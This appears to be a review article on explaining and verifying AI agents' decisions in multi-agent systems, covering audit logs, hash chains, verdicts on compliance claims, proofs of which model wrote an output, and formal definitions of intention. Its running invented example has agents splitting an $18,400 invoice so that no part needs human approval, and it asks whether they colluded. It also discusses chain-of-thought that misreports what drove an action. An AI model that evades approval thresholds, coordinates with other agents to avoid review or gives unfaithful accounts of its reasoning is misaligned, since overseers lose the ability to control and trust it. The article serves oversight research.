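# Explaining AI agents' decisions and verifying them after the fact in multi-agent systems

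## What it means to explain and to verify an agent's decision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by observing, choosing actions and using tools. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software and handle paperwork, and eventually someone has to work out what an agent did and why. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain a decision in a way people can follow, while auditors and security engineers try to establish facts that someone who wasn't there can check. People easily confuse the two and mistake a good explanation for verification, or the reverse.

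### A false invoice

The example from here on is an invented firm that uses three agents to pay its bills. The reader agent opens invoices that arrive by email and enters the supplier, amount and bank account in a table. The checker compares each entry with the firm's list of suppliers and its purchase orders. The payer sends the money. A written rule requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000.

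An invoice for $18,400 arrives in the name of a real supplier, for goods the supplier did deliver, but it lists a stranger's bank account. The invoice has two items, and the reader agent records them as two entries of $9,200 each. The checker agent finds the supplier and the order and tells the payer agent that both entries match. The payer agent makes two transfers. Neither reaches the approval threshold, so nobody at the firm approves them. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money.

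The roles are ordinary. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that takes invoices from a mailbox, extracts their data, matches vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, matching them to orders and detecting fraud. The threshold resembles one in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), whose model invoice agent may not release larger payments on its own. Only the chain of three agents is a little ahead of common practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, reports from talks with companies that few organisations deliberately connected their agents in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that divide work among several agents.

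Each of the three agents consists of a language model and a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it, which calls the model, carries out the tool calls and feeds the results back, so that the model can plan, act, take in the outcome and repeat. The harness also records what happened, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearsay*. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent under test as the harness and model working together. So when somebody blames "the checker", the fault may lie in either its model or its harness.

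A run is one execution of a task, from the assignment to the final result. In the invoice case, it lasts from the arrival of the email to the second transfer. The record, also called a log, trace or transcript, is what was stored about the run. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a full record as containing the prompts, the agent's replies, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer or action. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another and jointly produce an outcome. The agents don't need to converse. Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a sufficient connection, and in the invoice case the reader's table is such a file.

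A record can also differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Likewise, the payer's last message may read "supplier paid" when the supplier has received no money.

### What an investigator may ask

Suppose the firm calls in an investigator. "What happened?" turns out to cover at least six questions.

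1. What did each agent do? Which entries did the reader make, what did the checker look up, where did the payer send the money?
2. Who authorised it? The firm had given the payer standing permission for sums up to $10,000. Nobody approved $18,400.
3. Which step caused the loss? Had the checker compared bank accounts, the money would presumably have stayed where it was. Had the reader made a single entry, a person would have had to approve it, and might or might not have noticed.
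4. Did anyone break a stated rule? If the rule concerns payments, no. If it concerns invoices, yes.
5. For what reason did each agent act? The reader may have made two entries because the invoice lists two items, or because two entries keep each sum under the threshold.
6. Did the agents act jointly by design? Three agents that had settled on avoiding the approval could leave much the same messages as three that each made a small mistake.

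Existing lists cover the earlier questions better than the later ones. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have an auditor ask what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These five questions do not cover an agent's reasons or joint design. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agent systems, divides responsibility more finely: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one executed it, with what tool, under whose authority and against which constraints. It also omits the agent's reasons. Users, by contrast, want to know why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them, according to Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) in *Transparency in Agentic AI*.

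Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Reid and colleagues treat authorisation (did the agent have a mandate?) and attribution (whose actions produced the outcome?) as separate practices. The payer, for example, acted within its permission and still sent the money to a thief. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) regard an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into system factors such as design choices, contextual factors such as the agent's inputs, and errors in the agent's own observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The forged invoice is a contextual factor, and if the checker's instructions never mentioned bank accounts, that omission is a system factor. The cause of the loss may therefore lie outside the run, which is why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have system documentation and information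 about the tools as well as activity logs.

### Explaining and verifying

Explaining a decision means saying why it came about, while verifying a claim means using evidence to determine whether it is true. It is possible to succeed at either one and fail at the other.

Verification without explanation is the simpler case. The bank's statement lists two transfers of $9,200 to an account that does not belong to the supplier. This is enough to verify what the payer did without knowing why.

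Conversely, an explanation can be useful even if it is false. Suppose the firm asks the checker afterwards why it passed the entries, and the checker answers that the order number and the amount agreed. A manager notices that the answer leaves out bank accounts and adds the missing comparison. But the checker may have passed the entries because the reader's message described the supplier as "verified", and it would have passed anything with that word. The record fits both explanations, because the checker did fetch the order and the amount was on the page. If the second is true, the firm has fixed a real problem but not the weakness that led the checker to pass the entries.

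Verification has its own requirements, which Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Somebody must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" can't be verified because it specifies none of these. A claim that meets the requirements can be supported, contradicted or, when a required record is missing, undecidable. Suppose the bank and approval records for the month are complete. The two transfers contradict the firm's assurance that a person approves every large payment if the policy uses the word "invoice", but not if it uses "payment". The facts are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the wording the investigator fixed beforehand.

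A verdict of this kind can be quite secure even when the reason remains unknown. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, a user confirms an email in an agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on record that covers it. If the server's log is complete, the claim that every such email had prior approval is false. But even a complete set of records would not establish whether the user meant to send the email or understood what the confirmation was for.

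The checker's answer to the firm is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that the agent or someone else produces afterward. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for such explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the output. They describe a system in which a separate component learns to explain a model's decisions from examples of explanatory text. Such a component may become very convincing, but nothing in its training ties its text to what the model did. They worry about a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. This may be worse than having no explanation, because the judge will act on it.

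Chain of thought is not quite "post-hoc", since the model writes it before acting, but it may still be unfaithful. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn that reasoning traces are self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour. They recommend checking each stated intention against the matching tool call and its result. This would catch a checker that wrote "I will compare the bank account" and never did, but not one that made the comparison and then ignored the result.

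*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly observe the process behind a model's decision, so they assess whether an explanation is faithful using proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. An investigator can therefore be much more certain that the checker queried the order database than that the result caused its decision.

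### From one prediction to a run

Researchers developed most explanation methods for single predictions, where a model takes an input x and returns an output y = f(x). If a model rejects a loan application, for example, feature attribution ranks the entries on the form by how much each one affected the result. The question feature attribution answers is clear when there is one input and one output.

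A run has a different shape. Chaduvula and colleagues write it as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ the action it takes and oₜ the observation it gets back. For the checker, s₀ takes in its instructions and the reader's two entries. Action a₀ is a search for the supplier, and o₀ the reply that the supplier exists. Action a₁ fetches the order, and o₁ is an open order for $18,400. Then a₂ is the message to the payer that both entries match.

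One can still ask about a single step, but the question is now why the agent took that action at that point, given the information and alternatives it had. Taken alone, a₂ looks reasonable because the agent had found the supplier and the order, and the amounts added up. The mistake was that the agent never looked up the bank account, and ranking the inputs to a₂ might not reveal that omission. Success and failure are properties of the whole sequence. Each observation also becomes part of the next state. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reports runs of a handful of steps to thousands, and stresses that the significance of a step depends on what came before it.

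*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed model. At each step the agent observes xₜ and retrieves context from its memory mₜ, so that cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ). It reasons over both, rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ), and forms a plan. It then draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on the plan, the reasoning and the context. Finally it updates its memory, mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ stands for what it has just seen, done and got back. The random draw makes a decision harder to explain, because the same state might have led to another action. The checker passed the entries this time, but from the same state it might have stopped them four times in ten, and an honest explanation has to allow for that. The memory update adds a further problem, since a false item that enters memory can influence every later step.

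The record captures only part of this sequence. A harness can store the agent's actions and observations, as well as the text in the model's context. But a log of prompts, messages and tool calls does not include the numerical state inside the model that produced the action.

### What several agents add

With three agents there are three such sequences, and they are linked. The reader's last action is part of the checker's s₀, and the checker's a₂ is part of the payer's starting state.

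Agents that share context can therefore agree without confirming anything. The checker and the payer both take the account number from the reader's table, so their agreement is no further evidence that the number is correct. A shared design has a similar effect. Reid and colleagues note that when an organisation runs many instances of one specification, a single flaw can recur identically in all of them. If the three agents run on the same model, similar lapses by all three are weak evidence that they coordinated.

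Delegation makes it harder to say on whose behalf an agent acted. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) observes that in multi-agent systems, an agent's user is often another agent. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records agent B's call to an outside service but not the fact that agent A set the task. *SARC* points out that a summary such as "the agent decided to pay" also hides whether the decision was delegated or autonomous.

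Errors also pass from one step to the next, often unnoticed. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) tested a multi-agent system on matching nine invoices from three vendors with a firm's expense summary. The system's checks caught three extraction errors. Without those checks, each error would have produced a table with the right columns but empty or missing values in critical fields, and the later steps would have run on it without an error message. Qi and colleagues argue that by the time somebody notices a loss, the intervening steps may have obscured where it began.

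There may also be no single agent that made the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, as having nominal authority but little view of how the other agents reason, while the agent doing the work controls the action but lacks the wider context. The invoice case has a similar problem without an orchestrator, because different agents read, checked and paid the invoice, and the one that checked it had not split it. Reid and colleagues go further and argue that some outcomes have no single point of failure. That seems too strong for the invoice, where one comparison of account numbers would probably have prevented the loss. It is more persuasive about the missing approval, because two entries for two items, two matches with an order and two payments under the limit could each pass review on their own.

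Whether the agents avoided the approval on purpose is a separate question, and the word "collude" can mislead here. Reid and colleagues use it to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and they state that it does not imply intent. An investigator who asks about joint design also wants to know about intent.

The evidence on explaining and verifying agents' decisions includes formal results about what records can prove, formal definitions of intention, and methods for explaining agents' behaviour. Some studies try those methods with people, and others compare agents' stated reasons with what drove their actions. To find the responsible agent and step, researchers read records or use replay, which means restoring a run at an earlier step and executing it again. Tests for collusion use market data, conversations and the internal states of models. Evidence from outside the laboratory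 includes studies of what deployed agents record and a few investigated incidents.

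## What records can prove: formal results

An investigator opens the payer agent's log and finds two transfers of $9,200. Somebody may have altered those entries, and the payer may have made a third transfer that isn't in the log. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it records every relevant event. Cryptography can guarantee much about integrity but very little about completeness, and the main formal results about agents' records follow from that difference.

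### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studies a log in which the hash of entry number i is

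hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function, eᵢ is the entry in a fixed format, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Suppose entry 41 records the account that received the first transfer, and a clerk changes the account number. The entry no longer matches h₄₁. The clerk can recompute h₄₁, but then h₄₂ no longer matches, because the software computed it from the old h₄₁. To hide the change, the clerk has to recompute every hash from h₄₁ to the end of the log.

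A clerk who controls the whole log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for biosecurity screening of agents' designs, describes this weakness in its own log. A privileged user can rewrite the entries from any point and recompute the chain, or cut off the end, since the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. With digital signatures, the writer of the log signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. A clerk without the secret key cannot forge an entry, but the firm holds the key and can rewrite the log and sign it again.

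Detecting tampering by the firm itself requires a checkpoint outside its control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups an agent's events into batches and combines the hashes of each batch in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root that allows a short proof that a given event belongs to the batch. It then publishes a 32-byte value on a public blockchain that covers both this root and the previous batch's value, so a missing batch can also be detected. The firm cannot then rewrite a batch without contradicting the published value. The system caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

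Checkpoints protect only past events. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, already limited their guarantee to events before the logger turns dishonest, and noted that nobody knows when that happens. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise limit theirs to events before an attacker takes over the agent's machine. They also state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events it receives but cannot detect whether any are missing.

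Shaw showed that a log can lose events without anyone tampering with it. Shaw tested a service that allows or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and logs the decision. In a control experiment, Shaw set the database to report entries as saved before they had reached the disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified because each was missing only its newest entries.

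The remedy is to save each log entry before returning the decision, and to return no decision if the save fails. With this setting, Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests and found no returned decision missing from the log. The setting slowed the system to about 58 decisions a second for a single customer organisation, with acceptable delay on the test laptop. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them and 4,548 that arrived too late, so an entry reading "allowed" does not show that the call ran.

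Even this log is complete only for calls that go through the service. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, claims completeness for everything an agent does on its owner's computer, but assumes that the recording software and the hardware are trustworthy. An owner with full control of the machine could stop the recorder and rebuild the log. Even with hashing, completeness depends on who controls the path between the action and the log.

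### From logs to verdicts

Zhao and colleagues build on this observation to prove a few results about auditable claims. An auditable claim specifies in advance its policy, its scope, the records and their named writers, and the decision rule. For a claim that every action in some period met a policy, they give the exact condition for each of the three verdicts.

- Contradicted: the records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
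- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

The proofs also assume limits on who can falsify what. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. Zhao and colleagues call any history of the period that fits these assumptions a world. A decision rule is sound if, using only the records, it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

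The central lemma is that records can't settle a claim if they would be the same whether the claim was true or false. Suppose the firm claims that the payer made only approved transfers, and offers the payer's log as proof. In one world, the payer made two approved transfers and logged both. In another, it also made a third, unapproved transfer and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both worlds, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. A sound rule must return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

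Refuting a claim that the policy was followed is easier than proving it. Suppose the policy requires a grant (a recorded permission) for every action, and the records show an action that no grant in the complete grant log covers. The action took place in every world that fits these records, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. No grant covered it in any of those worlds, because a complete log would contain that grant. The claim is therefore false in all of them, and one such action is enough to refute it even if most of the other records are missing.

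Support is harder to establish, and three corollaries show why. The coverage corollary applies when, whatever happened, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. Adding such a violation to any world where the claim is true makes the claim false, but the records stay the same if the audited party omits the violation. By the lemma, no sound rule can then return "supported".

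The corollary on authorisation covers policies that require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the amount. If the independent records show no such approval for some action, one can imagine a twin world in which nobody gave it. The agent's log may contain a confirmation in both worlds, because the model allows invented approvals, though not invented actions. The records again match, but the claim is true in only one world.

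The last corollary shows that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot reveal an omitted action if they cover only what the audited party submits. An action that the agent never logged changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint computed from them, so every check passes whether or not the agent took that action. A log can therefore reach the top grade of the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues propose and still omit the one payment that matters to the audit.

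One authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim of compliance, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. A firm whose agents behaved perfectly in March cannot prove it from the agents' own logs, however carefully it signs them. The corollaries give necessary conditions for such evidence, but sufficiency requires something more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

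### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a constructed case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. The agent keeps one log, an authorisation server logs the grants in another, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries in a third.

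In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The claim about March is undecidable because a configuration contains no emails.

State B adds an email for which all three logs agree. The agent's log includes a reference to a grant, the server's log shows that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds after the approval, so this email met the policy. Proving the claim about March still requires the same match for every other delivery.

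In state C, the email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no corresponding grant. The gateway delivered the email to a press address. If the server's log is complete, the log contradicts the claim, and no further records can change that.

In state D, the agent's log records no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The person may or may not have approved the email, so the verdict is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, although the lost log is a finding about the firm's record-keeping.

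In State E, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but its verdict stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The emails in C and E look the same at the gateway and on the server, where each appears as a delivery without a grant, but the agent's log has an entry for only one of them. The agent is found at fault because of that honest entry. If the agent had left it out, the verdict would have been "undecidable". A firm that wanted to avoid unfavorable verdicts would therefore do better with a gap in its log. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would remove this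 advantage.

### How far the assumptions hold

The independent writer must be accurate. In the email case, that writer is another team in the same firm, and one manager might have authority over both teams. A careless reader can also misread an honest writer's log. If the auditor had used a log like Shaw's as the independent record, some of the "allowed" entries would have been for calls that never ran. An outside log can also accurately record false statements. When Dai and colleagues gave examiners such a log, most of what the examiners cited from it was the agent's own words.

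The verdict in state C depends on the assumption that nobody invents actions. The gateway shows that the email left from the agent's account, but a person could have used that account, as in state E. The agent's own entry settles who sent the email only if the entry cannot be false. Without the assumption, a member of the team could have sent the email and added an entry to blame the agent. The auditor cannot exclude this, so the verdict on the claim reverts to "undecidable". The assumption is reasonable for a public claim about the firm, because a firm rarely has a motive to invent violations by its own agent. It is less reasonable when employees, vendors and insurers are arguing over who caused a loss.

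P-7 is also a convenient policy because a machine can check it by comparing recipients, hashes and times. Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot check rules such as "discloses no identifying information", because somebody has to read the text and judge. The invoice firm might have a rule against splitting an invoice to avoid approval. Its log would show the two entries, but it has no field for their purpose. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their method. They suggest doing so by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the records and counting the wrong verdicts.

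### A valid permission at the end of a chain

The model covers one agent's compliance with one policy, and Zhao and colleagues leave responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work. In the false invoice case, for example, suppose the policy requires a grant for each transfer, the payer's standing permission counts as a grant, and both the bank's log and the log of grants are complete. Each $9,200 transfer then has a grant that covers it, so if the rest of the month is in order, the correct verdict is "supported", even though the money went to a thief.

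The verdict is right about the payer but doesn't explain how the payments came about. The firm meant to pay its suppliers' genuine invoices, one at a time. By the time the payer acted, nothing in its instructions could be traced to a single bill for $18,400. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Agents summarise, change or lose context at each hand-over, until the final action carries a valid credential but is no longer connected to the original authorisation.

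The firm could tighten the policy so that each grant names the invoice and the bank account. Then the missing grant would contradict the claim, as in state C. The auditor would know that the payer lacked permission, but not where in the chain the permission was lost. Finding that out requires a record of the hand-overs. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the common standards for online permissions handle one hand-over well, but no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hand-over. There is also no standard that makes agents' logs match if the agents belong to different organisations.

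*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes one such record. The software that runs an agent signs a hash of each output, and a separate ancestry record holds the authorisation for every hand-over. In the simpler designs, only the organisation that receives the task authorises the hand-over. A stricter design also requires the consent of the organisation that delegates the task, so someone who steals the receiver's key cannot forge a delegation from another organisation.

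In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it is acting on. In the invoice case, the payer's instruction to the bank would cite the checker's "match", which would cite the reader's two entries, and these would cite the email. An investigator could follow the citations back to the step where one bill became two. This works only if the agents influence each other solely through the recorded channel. The reader's table is a shared file, so the firm would have to put it on that channel too.

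Valid signatures and citations do not guarantee honest conduct either. Du and Chen describe an insider who issues a harmful command only when a certain innocent agent has sent a message, and then cites that message. Every signature is valid, and the innocent agent is a cause of the harm because it would not have happened without the message. Their system therefore blames an agent only if that agent also broke a stated duty. Under this test, the checker in the invoice case could escape blame if nobody had told it to compare bank accounts.

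### Proving which model wrote a message

All of this assumes that the agents' messages are authentic. The firm's log lists "both entries match" as output from the checker's model, but the harness wrote that log, and an outside vendor may run the model on its own computers. The vendor could have substituted a cheaper model, or somebody could have inserted the sentence into the log. Researchers have developed ways to show that a given model produced a given output from a given input, using cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware or a second run of the model.

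Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the cryptographic route, zero-knowledge proof. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The vendor then writes the model's whole computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime, and must convince the verifier that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. To check the large sums inside a neural network, the verifier sends random challenges, and a vendor that has cheated will almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the vendor proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand. The verifier learns that the equations hold without seeing the weights.

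Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues cite 803 seconds for one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that a text of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days if each new token needed its own proof. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. One proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only for models with at most a few hundred million weights. The vendor Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would make it practical to prove an agent's short messages.

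Checking less of the computation also saves time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to all the intermediate values, which takes about six milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. A full proof for the same seven-billion-weight model took 388 seconds. The lightweight proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and a single path covers only part of the computation.

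Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. The processor encrypts the memory in which the model runs, so the computer's operator cannot read or alter it. The processor also signs a measurement of the software present at launch, a step called attestation, and anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slows a model by about 1 to 3 percent if the software is well configured and by 30 to 40 percent if it is not. They did not test whether the protection works.

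Hardware protection may not hold against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so a customer also has to trust whoever guards the computers. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue read the memory traffic of recent server processors with a device attached to the memory, and Intel (2025) responded by repeating that it considers such attacks out of scope. This is a serious limit after an incident, because the party under suspicion may own the computers.

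The most direct check is to run the model again and compare the outputs, but the same model often gives different outputs for the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts, although the model always picked its most likely next token. This happens because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

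Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation is not random. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when they used the same weights, processor type, software versions, division of work among processors, and number of requests in the batch, except in a handful of routines where parallel additions finish in varying order. A vendor that records those five things makes its outputs checkable. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four types of graphics processor on ordinary processors.

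The verifier can check a random sample of the vendor's records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one false record in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 samples give a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. This deters a vendor that cheats regularly. But the investigator of the invoice needs the batch size for one particular message, and only the vendor could have recorded it.

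Vendors can also use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Estimates of how much it slows processing vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing this software cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes routines with negligible overhead for generating text. The large slowdown seems to come from particular implementations.

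Karvonen and colleagues use statistical tests where a verifier can't reproduce the vendor's output exactly. When the vendor and the verifier use the same seed for the random numbers that select each token, more than 98 percent of the tokens match. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model whose weights the vendor had compressed to save memory. A message as short as "both entries match" would provide little evidence of which of two similar models wrote it. Fingerprints of the model's internal values need only a couple of tokens, but they can't show that the model chose the words, because a dishonest vendor could write the message itself, feed it through the model and submit perfect fingerprints.

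Each technique also needs the vendor's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares proofs, trusted hardware and repeated runs, and concludes that none is sufficient for today's agents that call a vendor's model over the internet.

Suppose the vendor proves that y = f(x), where f is the model, x is the checker's full input, and y is its message, "both entries match". The input contained the order, the amount, and perhaps the reader's remark that the supplier was "verified". The proof is equally valid whether the order or the remark tipped the decision. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model does without the remark, which is a different computation. Someone who can rerun the model can try this, but a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide the model's weights, so it does not make a rerun possible.

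The checker's chain of thought does not solve this problem, because it is part of the output. If it includes "I compared the bank account", a proof shows that the model generated that sentence, but not that it compared anything. As *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out, a model can run correctly and still output a confident falsehood, and the proof will verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning text out of their record and keep only the model's proposed action, partly because such text varies between model versions.

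## Intention and responsibility: formal definitions and their limits in groups

To apply a rule against splitting invoices in order to avoid approval, the invoice firm's investigator needs a definition of intention that fits software. Because several agents handled the invoice, the investigator also needs a way to tell a joint plan from separate acts that happened to produce the same result.

### What an agent acts for

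In the first definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4. The fire gives him 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, which is more than 6, so Bob intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to burn regardless, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he would still set the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, though he knew the fire would destroy it.

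This version fails when an agent has several reasons and none is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't value. The gift costs her 3 and each of the three benefits is worth 2, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so the first version implies that she intended none of them. The second version counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Any two benefits are worth 4, which is more than 3, so each benefit belongs to such a set. The newsletter belongs to none, because removing it never changes the total.

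The third version adds circumstances. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to pick the minefield at random. The spy wanted this result but did not bring it about, so the definition also has to pick out the smallest set of circumstances in which the outcome gave the agent its reason. The full condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in circumstances W as π would have set it]

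Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π′ is an alternative policy. U is the agent's utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is for the agent, and E is the expected value. Y is the set of intended outcomes, and neither Y nor W may contain anything superfluous. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world, so if a man driving off to kill his uncle loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he did not intend that death.

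Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which used the same kind of comparison to determine which variables an agent intends to affect. To get from a variable to a particular outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner chose the best outcome that the agent considered possible. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with this definition using a recommendation algorithm that earns utility from watch time and shows a user addictive videos. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility. By the older definition, the algorithm intends the watching during sleep, which it cannot influence, and not the watching that its videos produce. The newer definition reverses both conclusions. Ward and colleagues also prove that whenever an agent intentionally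 causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

Under both definitions, the investigator has to choose which alternative actions to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a person who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Likewise, if the alternative is to ignore the invoice, the reader agent intended to get a bill recorded. If the alternative is a single entry for $18,400, the bill gets recorded either way, so the comparison isolates the reason for splitting it. The firm's rule requires this second comparison.

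### Side effects that the agent foresaw

Courts do not always excuse a foreseen side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on English and American criminal law to distinguish direct intent, where the result is the agent's aim, from oblique or indirect intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect of what the agent aims at. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends to destroy the plane, because means count as directly intended. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if the bomb explodes, so he obliquely intends their deaths. This is true even if the bomb is unreliable, because the deaths only have to be almost certain if his plan succeeds.

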